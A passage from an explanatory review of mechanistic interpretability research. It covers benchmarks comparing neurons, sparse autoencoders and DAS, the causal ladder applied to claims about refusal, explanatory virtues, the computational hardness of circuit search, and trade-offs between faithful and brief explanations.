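The autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons and often worse. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer because both went through the same selection. The comparison covers only variables that researchers had already thought of, so it does not test how well autoencoders find new ones.

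The result also supports Cammarata's return to neurons less than it may seem to. Cammarata's claim is about the neurons inside MLPs, but Mueller and colleagues call any single position in a list of activations a neuron, and most of their tests use the residual stream.

Swapping all of a layer's activations scored 100 per cent for the colour answer at the best layer, even though this doesn't separate the answer from anything else. The same swap averaged only 61 per cent across layers in Gemma-2, so the averages are more informative than the best-layer scores. The researchers also leave out examples that the model gets wrong, so an alignment can score perfectly without explaining any of the model's mistakes.

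*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported ten new methods from four teams. Combining the scores of several circuit methods produced the highest performance ratios. Another team got especially low distances by discarding connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. No method was best on both measures.

One team added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama-3.1, this raised accuracy from 58 to 70 per cent for the variable representing a city's country, but the version tested on the 1 carried in a sum did no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. An obvious control would be to run the same functions on a model with random weights.

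### What evidence a claim needs

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called the causal ladder. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | Evidence | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Observations, such as a probe's accuracy | That the model uses them |
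| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | An experiment on a set of prompts | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For this prompt, what change would have made the model refuse? | The same case under a different intervention, with a stated account of what stays fixed | That the same change works on other prompts |

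Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts and an intervention raises this to 70. The intervention may have turned 30 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 50 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers. The average effect is the same in both cases, but a safety team would care very much which had happened.

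With a network, an experimenter can settle this by running every prompt both ways, which doctors cannot do with patients in a drug trial. Counterfactuals about particular activations are therefore easier to check than the ladder might suggest. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher needs to know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. A steering vector that makes the model refuse does not establish this, because it may change several concepts at once.

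Geiger and colleagues place three requirements on representations, and under these even the claim that a network represents something needs more than evidence of association. An autoencoder's reconstruction error and the quality of its feature descriptions provide only that kind of evidence. Circuit searches use interventions, but showing that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour does not show that it is necessary.

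Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Because they relied partly on the verbs used, this figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. For example, "encodes" can count as a counterfactual claim even if its author meant only that a probe had succeeded.

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish, and argue that the task determines which ambiguities are acceptable. For example, a linear classifier works equally well after any reversible linear change to the representation, so it does not matter how the coordinates mix. To steer a concept, it may be enough to know which block of coordinates contains it, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires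 finding the individual elements.

Researchers can also use this approach to decide what data to collect. The sparse shift autoencoder, for example, learns from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts. If every pair that changes from praise to criticism also changes topic from films to restaurants, the method cannot separate sentiment from topic, however many pairs it is trained on. Researchers could check for this problem before using the result by looking for pairs in which only one of the two changes.

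### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that any mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could turn out false. To choose between explanations that meet these four conditions, they propose a set of virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

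From Bayesian accounts of explanation, they take accuracy, the probability an explanation gives to the data it was built to fit, and precision, which rewards narrow predictions. From Thomas Kuhn, they take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, the last of which measures success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explanations should appeal to general laws. The physicist David Deutsch adds that good explanations are hard to vary, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as being at a local maximum of

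log(accuracy) − complexity.

An explanation is hard to vary when no small change to it improves its fit by more than it adds in complexity. An explanation that its author can defend against any result by adding an exception is easy to vary.

Existing methods pass some of these tests and fail others. Sparse autoencoders make testable predictions, but researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason, and some features have little effect on what the model does. Circuit analysis is causal and falsifiable, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few laws that predict which circuits a new model will contain. The transfer test requires such laws. The circuit that continues repeated sequences is a promising case, since models seem to reuse it for many tasks.

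Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs most, a method that uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the real accuracy.

The equality network shows why. With whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, it has about a trillion possible inputs, and running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. But its answer depends only on |a − b| and |c − d|, so someone who has worked out when it fails can show with a short calculation that it is wrong on about 0.5 per cent of inputs. The explanation "it compares the pairs" would not support this proof, because it leaves out when the comparison fails. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

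### Searches that take too long

Adolfi and colleagues study how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs when each neuron counts as a separate part. A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the whole network when it runs alone. They prove that finding one below a given size is NP-hard, even for a single input. This means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard even when the network has only a few layers.

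Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is even harder than finding one for a single input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, so researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem and use good existing software on it. This shortcut probably isn't available when the circuit must work for every input, because even checking such a circuit is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

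They prove similar results for finding small sets of neurons whose removal or patching changes the output, and for finding neurons that every sufficient circuit shares. Counting the sufficient circuits for one input, which would test uniqueness, is also intractable, so researchers can do it by brute force only in networks as small as the XOR examples.

Accepting an approximate answer helps less than one might hope. For the smallest sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, methods that can come within any chosen percentage of its size, and three kinds of probabilistic method. These results do not rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times larger than necessary. The proofs also require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, and the researchers leave the effect of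 relaxing this requirement to future work.

Some more modest searches are feasible. In a quasi-minimal circuit, researchers know at least one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour, though others may be unnecessary. They can find such a circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron deleted. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 deletions, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible circuits. ACDC, the automatic method used on the Pythia models, works in much the same way, which helps explain why it finds useful circuits that contain unnecessary parts. Checking for backup routes is also feasible if researchers suspect only a few neurons.

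These are worst-case results, and a trained network could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their results also apply to searches over neurons. A framework that first identified larger parts would have fewer combinations to search, though it would still need to justify its choice of parts.

### When the tests conflict

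On whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, two explanations of the equality network compete:

- Short: it compares the two pairs and then compares the results.
- Long: it does the same, except that it outputs False when both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

The short explanation matches the network's output on about 99.5 per cent of inputs. The long one matches it on all of them, so it is more faithful, but it takes more bits to state.

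Combining faithfulness and brevity in one formula does not settle which explanation of a network is better, because the result depends on how much data the explanation has to cover. Suppose the exception takes 40 bits to describe, and leaving it out adds an average of 0.044 bits per input to record where the network departs from the short explanation. The short explanation then gives the smaller total up to about 900 inputs, and the longer one, which includes the exception, gives the smaller total after that.

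The short explanation, "It compares the pairs", transfers better to other networks. If another network had 0.98 in its last step instead of 0.99, its errors would begin when one difference was more than 99 times the other. The short explanation would still describe both networks approximately, but the long one would need a new number.

A realist would put faithfulness first and prefer the long explanation, or better still the weighted sums that imply its exception. Realists also value brevity, but mainly as a sign of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the virtues on this ground and rank simplicity among the most important ones for choosing between valid explanations. Evidence that an explanation is false would still count against it, however simple it was.

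A pragmatist would first ask what the explanation is for. The short explanation is better for teaching someone how the network works or for predicting its answers when the numbers are all similar in size. Someone checking whether an attacker could make the network fail needs the long one. For a pragmatist, uniqueness matters only if the competing explanations would lead to different decisions.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical test supports a wider conclusion only if explanations that would fail later would also fail the test. If researchers tested the equality network only on numbers from 0 to 10, both explanations would predict every answer correctly. The researchers would have no practical reason to prefer the longer explanation until someone used the network on larger numbers.
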